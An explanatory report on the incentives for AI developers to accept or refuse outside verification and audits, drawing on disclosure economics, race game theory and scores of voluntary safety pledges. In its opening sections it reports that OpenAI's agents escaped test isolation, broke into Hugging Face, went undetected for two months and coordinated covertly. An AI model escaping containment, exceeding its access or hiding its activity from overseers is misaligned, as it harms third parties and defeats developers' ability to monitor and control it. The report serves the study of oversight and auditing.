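# Why AI developers accept or refuse outside checks on their claims

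## What is checked, by whom, and what a developer gains or loses

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models are usually called developers, and the handful that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Developers regularly make claims about their models, such as that a model will refuse to help someone build a weapon, that thieves cannot copy it, or that staff tested it thoroughly before release. Most of the evidence for these claims is on the developer's own computers, so an outsider who wants to check them needs either the developer's consent or a legal right to access. Developers have reasons both to give consent and to withhold it.

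When a developer says it tested a model in an isolated environment, it means that the model could not reach the internet, the company's other systems or other copies of itself during testing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that isolation of this kind had failed. Its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools) had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They had been hacking through other systems for two months without anyone noticing, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) recounts that about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate.

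To confirm the isolation claim, an outsider would need the network settings in force on the day of the test, since a diagram shows only the intended design. They would also need logs of outgoing connections, a list of the passwords and keys within the agents' reach, and transcripts of what the agents wrote and did. They would want to interview the engineers, who know about exceptions that nobody wrote down. Interviews "help you find your blind spots," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

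The outsider would also need some assurance that the test they examined resembled the tests they did not, which is even harder to get. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but only the week of the attack, The Indian Express reported. That left most of the two months unexamined. Explaining the failure requires even more access. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and took part in the investigation, wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

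### Verification, evaluation and audit

Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, using evidence the developer does not control alone. For example, someone might read the logs to see whether the test environment was isolated. Evaluation means testing a model or a safeguard to learn what it does, whether or not the developer has claimed anything about it. An evaluator might put a model in the environment and watch whether it can get out. An audit is a structured outside review of the developer's claims, systems and practices, usually against a stated standard. An auditor of containment would ask how the company isolates all its models, who approves exceptions and what happened the last time one escaped.

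In practice, the different kinds of checks overlap, and so do the people who do them. Specialist nonprofits and small firms do most of the evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about dangerous biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four, although the disclosure standard SecureBio follows says an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has taken on something closer to verification. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

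Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Consulting firms are more recent entrants. Anthropic took on Accenture in September 2026, while Accenture was also working with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address this overlap. Accounting firms are mainly discussed as a precedent. They show that outsiders can review very sensitive records, but the collapse of Enron showed what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. Academics have the skills and more independence, but they often lack computing power and access.

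People disagree about who should do the checking. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial reporting. Public bodies did more of the auditing where potential harms were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and checking was expensive. The paper concluded that governments should be directly involved in the most safety-critical model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals, and that private firms could handle governance reviews, security reviews and tests run through the ordinary user interface. It did not measure whether the audits in each industry worked.

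*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favors private auditors under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire and keep the experts and to match the industry's pace. Many of its co-authors work for organizations that do such assessments, which is a reason for some caution, though one co-author, Robert Trager, also co-wrote the 2024 study.

### From verifiable claims to levels of assurance

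Much of the vocabulary of the present debate comes from a workshop held in April 2019. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with more than fifty authors from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes, developed the workshop's ideas. By then, over 80 organizations had published principles for responsible AI, but outsiders had little means of telling whether anyone followed them. The report proposed that developers make *verifiable claims*, statements that are precise enough to be false and whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. One of its examples, "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified," comes close to meeting that standard. Another, "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests," would be much harder to test.

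Claims, Arguments, Evidence is a method borrowed from nuclear and aviation safety. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and explains how the evidence supports the claim. In the isolation example, a smaller claim might be that no agent held a working password to another system. The evidence would be an inventory of passwords, and for the argument the developer would have to explain why the inventory is complete.

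"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) gives three reasons for wanting developers' claims to be verifiable. People affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinize developers; customers and governments can raise their standards once they can tell good conduct from bad; and developers who cannot check on one another may cut corners to keep up. In its summary of the report, OpenAI repeated the question of whether a developer can verify that its competitors "will follow best practices rather than cut corners." It also said it would look to adopt several of the report's ten mechanisms.

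One of the ten was third-party auditing, for which Brundage and colleagues recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund it. They accepted that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, personal data and information that criminals could misuse, but worried that developers could also use these reasons as an excuse to evade scrutiny. They suggested that developers show the private material to an auditor, who would publish a conclusion, but left open who would pay.

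The 2026 paper, whose lead author is again Miles Brundage, is far more specific. It defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside review that uses deep, secure access to non-public information, both to verify what a developer claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. In the level descriptions, black-box access means an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, white-box access means they can also inspect the model's internals, and gray-box access lies between the two. The costs and dates below are the paper's own rough estimates from January 2026.

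| Level | Time | Access | What can still escape the auditor | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff across several departments | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
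| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; internal safety communications | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

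At AAL-1, an auditor would largely accept the developer's written statement that its test environment was isolated. At AAL-2, the auditor would read a sample of the logs, ask about earlier incidents and question the engineers, and might well catch sloppiness. At AAL-3, the auditor would monitor systems as they run and could probably detect most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can, as one government might assume of a company in a rival country.

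Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They argue for higher levels largely because of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor correctly assesses one part of a company but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, a developer may run a well-guarded public product alongside an unreleased model with far wider permissions. An accurate audit of the product alone would then mislead readers about the company.

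### The developer's ledger

With each step up the table, the developer gives up more, but customers and officials have more reason to believe the result. The decision therefore depends on how the developer weighs the gains and losses listed below.

| Entry | Side | How it reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and fees | Cost | Engineers prepare systems and records and answer questions; someone pays the auditor |
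| Delay | Cost | A release waits for the tests while rivals ship |
| Leaked secrets | Cost | Outsiders, some of whom also work with rivals, learn how the models work |
| Evidence usable in court | Cost | Written findings can show what managers knew, and when |
| Bad publicity | Cost | Journalists report the findings, and the limits on access too |
| Customers | Benefit | Hospitals and agencies can buy without testing the model themselves |
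| Investors and insurers | Benefit | They can price the risk on better information |
| Staff | Benefit | Employees with worries gain an outsider to tell |
| Regulators | Benefit | The developer can document that it followed the rules |
| Legal protection | Benefit | The developer can show that it took care, or qualify for a statutory defense |
| Rivals bound too | Benefit | Competitors cannot gain by skipping the same precautions |

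For companies of this size, fees probably matter less than the risk of exposing secrets. When Anthropic let a METR team work inside the company in October 2026, it kept the right to black out customer data, privileged information (chiefly confidential exchanges with lawyers) and some details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This list gives a fair idea of what a developer fears losing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Other industries limit the risk with "clean rooms," closed environments in which a few named people may study a rival's confidential records before a merger. For AI, engineers have tried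 a secure computing environment that protects both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model, but so far only on small systems outside commercial use.

Developers can get bad publicity whether or not they accept outside checks. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 and soon drew criticism for how narrow their access was. One example came from Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing lawsuits has to assume that its opponents will try to obtain whatever its assessors write.

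The benefits are less certain than the drawbacks, which already appear in contracts and lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues argue that audited developers will win contracts with governments and regulated industries, and that insurers will offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. These are mostly forecasts by people who want auditing to grow. Even they doubt that markets will be enough, since some developers sell little to businesses and others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. No single developer can secure the last benefit in the table, because if only the careful companies submit to audits, they bear the expense and the public remains exposed to the rest.

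### Five legal terms

Several of these effects can be either a gain or a loss for a developer, depending on the kind of legal claim it faces.

*Negligence* means causing harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. Suppose a model escapes from a test environment and damages another firm's computers. If an auditor had reviewed the environment and found it sound, that would be evidence that the developer was careful, whereas a warning about a gap that the developer left open would help the damaged firm show that it was careless. Standards of care for frontier AI are still unsettled, which increases both the value of a recognized audit to a careful developer and the legal risk of ignoring an auditor's warning.

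Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. US courts apply this rule to some defective products and to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Using an audit to prove care then does little for the developer's defense, though the audit may still prevent the accident.

A *deceptive business practice* is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The authorities generally do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was physically harmed. If a developer advertises isolated testing and the tests were not isolated, the advertisement alone may be enough for a case. This is awkward for the program of 2020, because making a claim precise enough for outsiders to verify also allows a prosecutor to disprove it. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the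 company to say something vaguer.

A *safe harbor* protects someone from legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. Evaluators want one because a developer might sue them over an unwelcome finding or suspend their accounts for probing a model. Developers want one in return for accepting checks. Brundage and colleagues support narrow protection for good-faith testers who disclose their findings responsibly. They point out that developers could promise much of this protection by contract without waiting for legislators. They are warier of protecting developers, because broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit would give companies "something for nothing."

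An *affirmative defense* is a fact that, if the defendant proves it, defeats or reduces a claim even when everything the plaintiff alleges is true. Legislators can write a safe harbor in this form. A developer might escape some liability by proving that it had passed a review by an independent verification organization, a private body that government has approved to assess AI developers. Because the developer would have to prove this, it would have a reason to commission the review and keep the records before anything went wrong.

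## What economic theory says about voluntary disclosure and competition

Economists studied a simpler version of the developer's decision decades before frontier models existed. In their version, a seller knows how good its product is, buyers do not, and the seller can choose to prove it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, almost every seller will offer proof even if no law requires it. Economists call this result unraveling.

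### Why almost every firm should disclose

Suppose a product's quality, q, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. For an AI developer, q might measure how well its model resists misuse. The firm knows q but buyers do not, so buyers pay a price equal to the average quality they expect. The firm can stay silent or show proof of q. Proof is free, and nobody can fake it.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50. A firm with a quality of 80 could get 80 by proving its quality, and every other firm above 50 would also gain by proving its own. Buyers would then infer that the firms still silent lie between 0 and 50, and would pay them only 25. That would give every firm above 25 a reason to disclose, which would lower the price of a silent firm's product to 12.5. In general, when the firms below some level t are silent, buyers pay t/2 for their products. A firm just under t can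 then nearly double its price by disclosing, so the process stops only when t reaches zero.

If this argument described AI, nobody would need to compel developers to accept outside checks, because refusing one would amount to admitting that their model was the worst on the market. Yet some developers refuse, or agree only to narrow checks. The argument holds only if disclosure is free and buyers know the firm has evidence, are suspicious of silence, and themselves suffer from poor quality. All four conditions are doubtful for AI.

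### Costs of disclosing

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia added a proprietary cost, which is the loss a firm suffers when disclosure gives useful information to its competitors. For a developer, this is the cost of leaked secrets. Call the cost of disclosing c. A firm of quality q keeps q − c if it discloses and gets t/2 if it stays silent. The firm exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

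t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If the cost of proving quality, c, is 15, firms with quality below 30 stay silent and buyers pay 15 for their products. A firm of quality 25 could prove that its product is worth more, but it would have only 10 left after paying for the proof. If c is 50, all firms stay silent, because even a firm of quality 100 would raise its price only from 50 to 100, and the cost would equal the gain.

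In this example, buyers judge the silent firms correctly as a group, and each of those firms is right to stay silent. A developer's refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a bad model when checks are expensive, and it is no evidence when c is 50.

The law can add a cost that depends on what the check finds. An auditor's report of serious gaps is more useful to a plaintiff than a report of minor ones. Suppose the legal cost is k(100 − q), so that a perfect result costs nothing and each point short of perfect adds k. The threshold is then given by

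t − c − k(100 − t) = t/2, so t = (c + 100k)/(0.5 + k).

With c at 15 and k at 0.25, the threshold rises from 30 to about 53.

| Cost of disclosing, c | Legal cost per point short of 100, k | Firms that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None, except the very worst |
| 15 | 0 | Those below 30 |
| 50 | 0 | All |
| 0 | 0.25 | Those below about 33 |
| 15 | 0.25 | Those below about 53 |

A safe harbor that removed k would return the threshold to 30. Firms between 30 and 53, some of them better than average, would start to disclose. Firms below 30, which the public has most reason to worry about, would still stay silent. Getting them to disclose requires either lowering c or penalizing silence. If a firm pays a penalty p for staying silent, the threshold without k becomes 2(c − p). With c at 15, a penalty of 5 lowers the threshold to 20, and a penalty of 15 lowers it to zero, so every firm discloses.

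A developer that stays silent still faces legal risks, since an injured person's lawyers may obtain its internal test results anyway. In the formula, k is only the extra exposure from having an outsider examine the problem and write it down. A legislator who wants to know how much a safe harbor would achieve needs an estimate of k, which is much harder to get than a list of the lawsuits a developer fears.

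### Firms that may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye, another accounting theorist, showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that when buyers do not know whether a firm has any evidence, some firms can withhold bad news even if disclosure is free.

Suppose that one firm in four has never tested its product and so has no results to disclose. These untested firms have an average quality of 50. If the tested firms below 33.3 also stay silent, they too make up a quarter of all firms, with an average quality of 16.7. Buyers cannot tell the two groups apart, so they pay the average across both, which is 33.3. A tested firm of quality 20 therefore gains by staying silent, while one of quality 40 does better by disclosing its results.

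The share of AI developers with no test results to disclose could be large, because many of the tests outsiders want are new and nobody has agreed on a standard set. A developer that has published no result for, say, sabotage by its own agents may have run the test and disliked the answer, or may never have run it. Requiring all developers to run the same tests would rule out the second explanation, even if they could still choose whether to publish the scores.

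### Audiences that give silence the benefit of the doubt

Unraveling also depends on buyers who reason several steps ahead. If buyers instead assume that a silent firm is average and pay it 50 whatever other firms do, half of all firms stay silent even when disclosure is free. Now suppose that only half the buyers think this way, the others reason correctly, and firms receive the average of what the two groups would pay. A disclosure cost of 15 then puts the threshold at about 53, which is the same effect as the legal cost above.

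Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test how people actually behave. One player (the sender) saw a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to another player (the receiver), who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie, and showing the number cost nothing. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was higher. In theory, senders should therefore show every number from 2 upward, and a receiver who sees nothing should guess 1.

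In an experiment by Jin and colleagues, senders showed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to guess, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback about which numbers had been hidden, many receivers were too trusting when senders showed them nothing.

Most audiences for AI safety claims get little feedback of that kind. Customers seldom learn what a silent developer's tests would have shown, and an accident may reveal the reason for a refusal only years later. Large corporate customers and government agencies may be more suspicious than the players were, because they employ people to ask for missing documents. The experiment used numbers and small payments, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in the AI market.

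### Harm to people who are not customers

Even well-informed and suspicious buyers pay only for the kinds of quality that matter to them. A hospital wants to know whether a model will leak its patients' records, but it has less reason to pay extra for proof that the developer's agents won't break into another company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

If each extra point of quality raises the price by only b instead of a full unit, the threshold becomes 2c/b. With c at 15 and b at 0.5, firms below 60 stay silent. If b is 0.3, all firms do. This weak link between quality and price is probably the most serious gap between the 1981 result and AI safety, and better-informed customers would not close it, because many of the harms that governments worry about most, such as help with building a biological weapon, would fall mainly on people who never bought the product.

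### Two developers deciding at once

When developers compete, what one gains by submitting to an outside check also depends on what its rival does. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to submit. If both submit, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one submits, it loses time and secrets and gets 0, while its rival ships first and gets 4. If neither submits, each gets 1, because neither gains an edge and customers trust neither of them. The table shows A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

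| What A does | B submits | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A submits | 3 | 0 |
| A refuses | 4 | 1 |
| A refuses and pays a penalty of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without the penalty, A does better by refusing, whether B submits (4 rather than 3) or refuses (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both refuse and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both submitted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

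A penalty of 2 for refusing makes submitting the better choice for each developer, whatever the other does. If B submits, A gets 3 by submitting and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 0 by submitting and −1 by refusing. Both developers therefore submit, and neither is penalized. Refusing was worth only 1 more than submitting, so any certain penalty above 1, or any reward above 1 for submitting, would have the same effect. But if regulators impose the penalty of 2 in fewer than half of cases, refusing remains the better choice. An outright refusal is hard to hide, but a developer can also submit and hold back the most awkward records, and then the chance of getting caught matters a great deal.

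Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed the same problem without a formal model in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they expect others to do so, if joint cooperation is worth more (the 3 in the game), if a company that cooperates alone loses less (the 0), if one that exploits its rival gains less (the 4), and if a general failure to cooperate is worse for everyone (the 1). A fine lowers the 4 and the 1. A contract that stops evaluators from passing secrets to rivals would mainly raise the 0, and it needs no legislation.

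Developers face the same choice with every new model, so they can punish each other for past refusals. Suppose each promises to submit to outside checks as long as the other does, and to refuse forever after a breach. A developer that keeps the promise gets 3 every round, while one that breaks it gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if the developer values each round at least one third as much as the round before. This assumes the rival notices a breach after one round. If noticing takes longer, breaking the promise becomes more attractive. A developer that values each round at 70 percent of the one before will keep the promise if the rival would notice a breach after three rounds, but will break it if the rival would take four.

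### Races in which safety costs time

Models of AI races usually concern precautions rather than outside checks, but both can slow a developer down while its rivals continue. In one of the first, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each team has some level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, the fastest team builds the transformative AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. More teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger. So can more information about each team's capability, because a team that knows it is narrowly behind can see what it would gain by taking fewer precautions.

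*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Developers that follow safety procedures incur a cost and advance more slowly than those that ignore them. In the baseline model, only the unsafe developer bears the risk, which makes caution more attractive than it would be if the damage fell on everyone.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about information challenges the expectation that verification will calm a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives their finding some support. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but increased the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's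 behavior and the fear of falling behind drove the unsafe choices, along with attitudes to risk.

Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about openness, because the firms they model can see what a rival does and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms advances until it decides to stop for good, and progress by the leader raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both advance only up to a limit. If they find out after a long enough delay, it can be rational for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. The 2016 model cannot show this effect, because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot react.

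*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of development's top speed. There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays level with or behind safety research. Two equally capable firms are jointly better off keeping pace with safety research than racing if the yearly risk from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where α is the rate at which a firm's profits grow from its own progress at top speed and β is the rate at which they shrink from its rival's. For example, if profits would grow by 30 percent a year with both firms racing, and safety research moves at half the top speed, the pair does better by holding back once the risk exceeds about 15 percent a year.

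That condition concerns what the firms would prefer jointly, but each may still be tempted to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh show that the temptation grows if rivals can see a new capability only after the firm deploys it, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Outside checks on unreleased models could shorten the delay before rivals find out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, so competition may lengthen the delay.

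The type of information disclosed probably matters as well. Proof that a rival is taking precautions makes it safer for a developer to take them too, but proof that the rival is slightly ahead may make it riskier. An outside review can reveal both, which is one reason for developers to let an auditor see their capabilities but limit the public report to their precautions.

### Whether refusing is really in a developer's interest

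The prisoner's dilemma assumes that a developer gains by refusing when its rival submits. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the equivalent assumption about racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), arguing that people overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the same is true of outside checks, the payoff of 4 in the table is too high.

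Suppose the payoff from refusing while the rival submits is 2. A developer now does better to submit if its rival submits, because it gets 3 rather than 2, and to refuse if its rival refuses. The developers can therefore settle into either both submitting or both refusing, and each should submit if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. No permanent penalty is needed to keep both submitting, and a credible public commitment by both might be enough.

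Some executives talk as if they were in this position. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives can say such things without giving anything up, and a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say them. But the statements fit the paper's finding that when risk is high relative to the profit from further progress, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

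The paper then allows each firm to suspect that the other will never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end. Faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm that will soon see its rival stop has a reason to wait for that before stopping itself. Similarly, two developers willing to accept outside checks could each wait for the other to sign first, although they could avoid this by signing their contracts on the same day.

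### Why there may be too little verification

A developer that accepts an outside check also creates benefits for others that it isn't paid for. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make this argument about deployers, the firms that put AI agents to work, and the effort they spend verifying what their agents do. Each deployer's effort creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that others can use. Because the deployer pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, it verifies less than would be best for society.

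In their model, a deployer chooses its effort, v, so that

κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V.

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, which rises as effort increases. On the right, ϑ is the share of the damage to society that the deployer has to bear, 1 − τ is how far the agents depart from what people intended, and L is the amount of work that agents do. The last term is how much of that work becomes verifiable when total effort, V, goes up slightly. The best outcome for society requires deployers to act as if ϑ were 1. Suppose that the cost of one more unit of effort equals the deployer's current level of effort, v, and that everything on the right except ϑ is fixed at 100. The best level of effort for society is then 100, but a deployer that bears a tenth of the damage stops at 10, and one that bears none makes no effort.

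Catalini and colleagues recommend making deployers bear more of the damage, through measures such as strict liability or compulsory insurance. These measures address the harm more directly than the problem of shared knowledge. A firm that pays for every accident it causes still has no reason to value what its rivals learn from its tests, and it may prefer that they learn nothing. Solving that part of the problem requires public funding or a rule that makes everyone contribute.

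*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies similar reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. Firms that produce them capture only a fraction of the value that a valid benchmark creates, so they invest too little in recruiting experts and checking questions. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, written at the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026) models owners who can pay to control AI agents that divert computing power to unauthorized tasks. Each owner takes the risk of an economy-wide loss as given, although everyone's agents add to it. If all owners simply verify more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which offsets part of the gain. But a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off.

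None of the three papers models a developer deciding whether to let in an outside evaluator, so their results apply only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for shared knowledge, because a weakness an evaluator finds in one company's safeguards often exists in another's. The size of the shortfall remains an open question. The papers derive the shortfall from assumptions about who benefits, and none measures how much checking developers do or how much would be best.

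### What a developer can know and prove

The disclosure models assume that a firm's proof cannot be faked. But an auditor with limited access can miss deliberate concealment, and a developer can choose which AI model, which test and which period to open up, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Even a perfectly suspicious audience can assume the worst about missing information only if it knows what is missing, and outsiders often have no list of the AI models a company runs or the tests it has carried out.

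The assumption that the firm knows its own quality is also doubtful, because a developer may sincerely vouch for a system it does not understand. OpenAI, for example, could not have disclosed the problem with its agents until it noticed what they were doing. Developers increasingly use AI models to check the work of other models, and Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence because the models may share the same blind spots.

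A firm may also choose not to test its product if the law requires it to publish any test it runs but does not require it to run any. In the earlier example, an untested firm sells at 50, and a firm that tests can also expect 50 on average, since the result is as likely to be above 50 as below it. With c at 15 and k at 0.25, testing and publishing would cost an average of 27.5, so a firm that cares only about profit would rather not test. Such a law needs to require testing as well, or it may reduce the amount of evidence that exists.

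The 1981 models assume that sellers already know everything about their product. An AI developer that does not know how safe its model is may also accept a check in order to learn from it. For example, it might find out that an agent can escape from its test environment before one does. The value of finding this out depends on how much of the damage the developer would have to pay for.

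## Voluntary safety pledges since 2023 and how far they were kept

The first large set of safety promises by AI developers included no way to detect violations, which developers would need to hold one another to the promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In the two commitments on outside testing, the companies promised to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behavior (known as red-teaming), and to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies did so and set no penalty if they did not.

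In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists most of the same American developers, along with Mistral of France and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories' promises on outside testing largely repeated those the White House had obtained: internal and external red-teaming, and incentives for third parties to find and report problems. They also promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks and to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments, though each company could decide what was appropriate.

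In a separate pledge at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to give government testers access to their models before release. By late April 2024, three had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Scores from public documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to establish how much of the White House pledge each company had demonstrably kept, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

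The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77, Microsoft with 73, and Amazon and Meta with 67 each. Apple came last with 13, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the higher scores partly reflect which companies were willing to sign early, and are weaker evidence that signing changed what companies did.

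| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Red-team for every risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

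Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with governments. They had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) test their models.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run a copy. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it reports. Companies also did badly on bounties and other outside reporting, with an average of 34 percent and eight companies at zero. This is surprising, because a bounty is of little use if outsiders have not heard of it. The best-kept commitment was labeling AI-generated sound and images, at 92 percent, partly because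 companies that made no such models received the points automatically.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is one of two indexes that score developers repeatedly. It covers what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in the companies and questions covered may account for part of the rise and fall.

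The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public documents, press reports and test results, and sent the developers a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then assigned grades using their own judgment, with no fixed weights. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A), Anthropic received 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta came fourth with 1.32 and Mistral last with 0.33. Some indicators reflect the institute's own aims, including one on whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

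The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. One wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint." OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered to pay their outside testers. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use of the model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Mistral and Z.ai received some credit for signing in Seoul, though neither had published a safety framework two years later.

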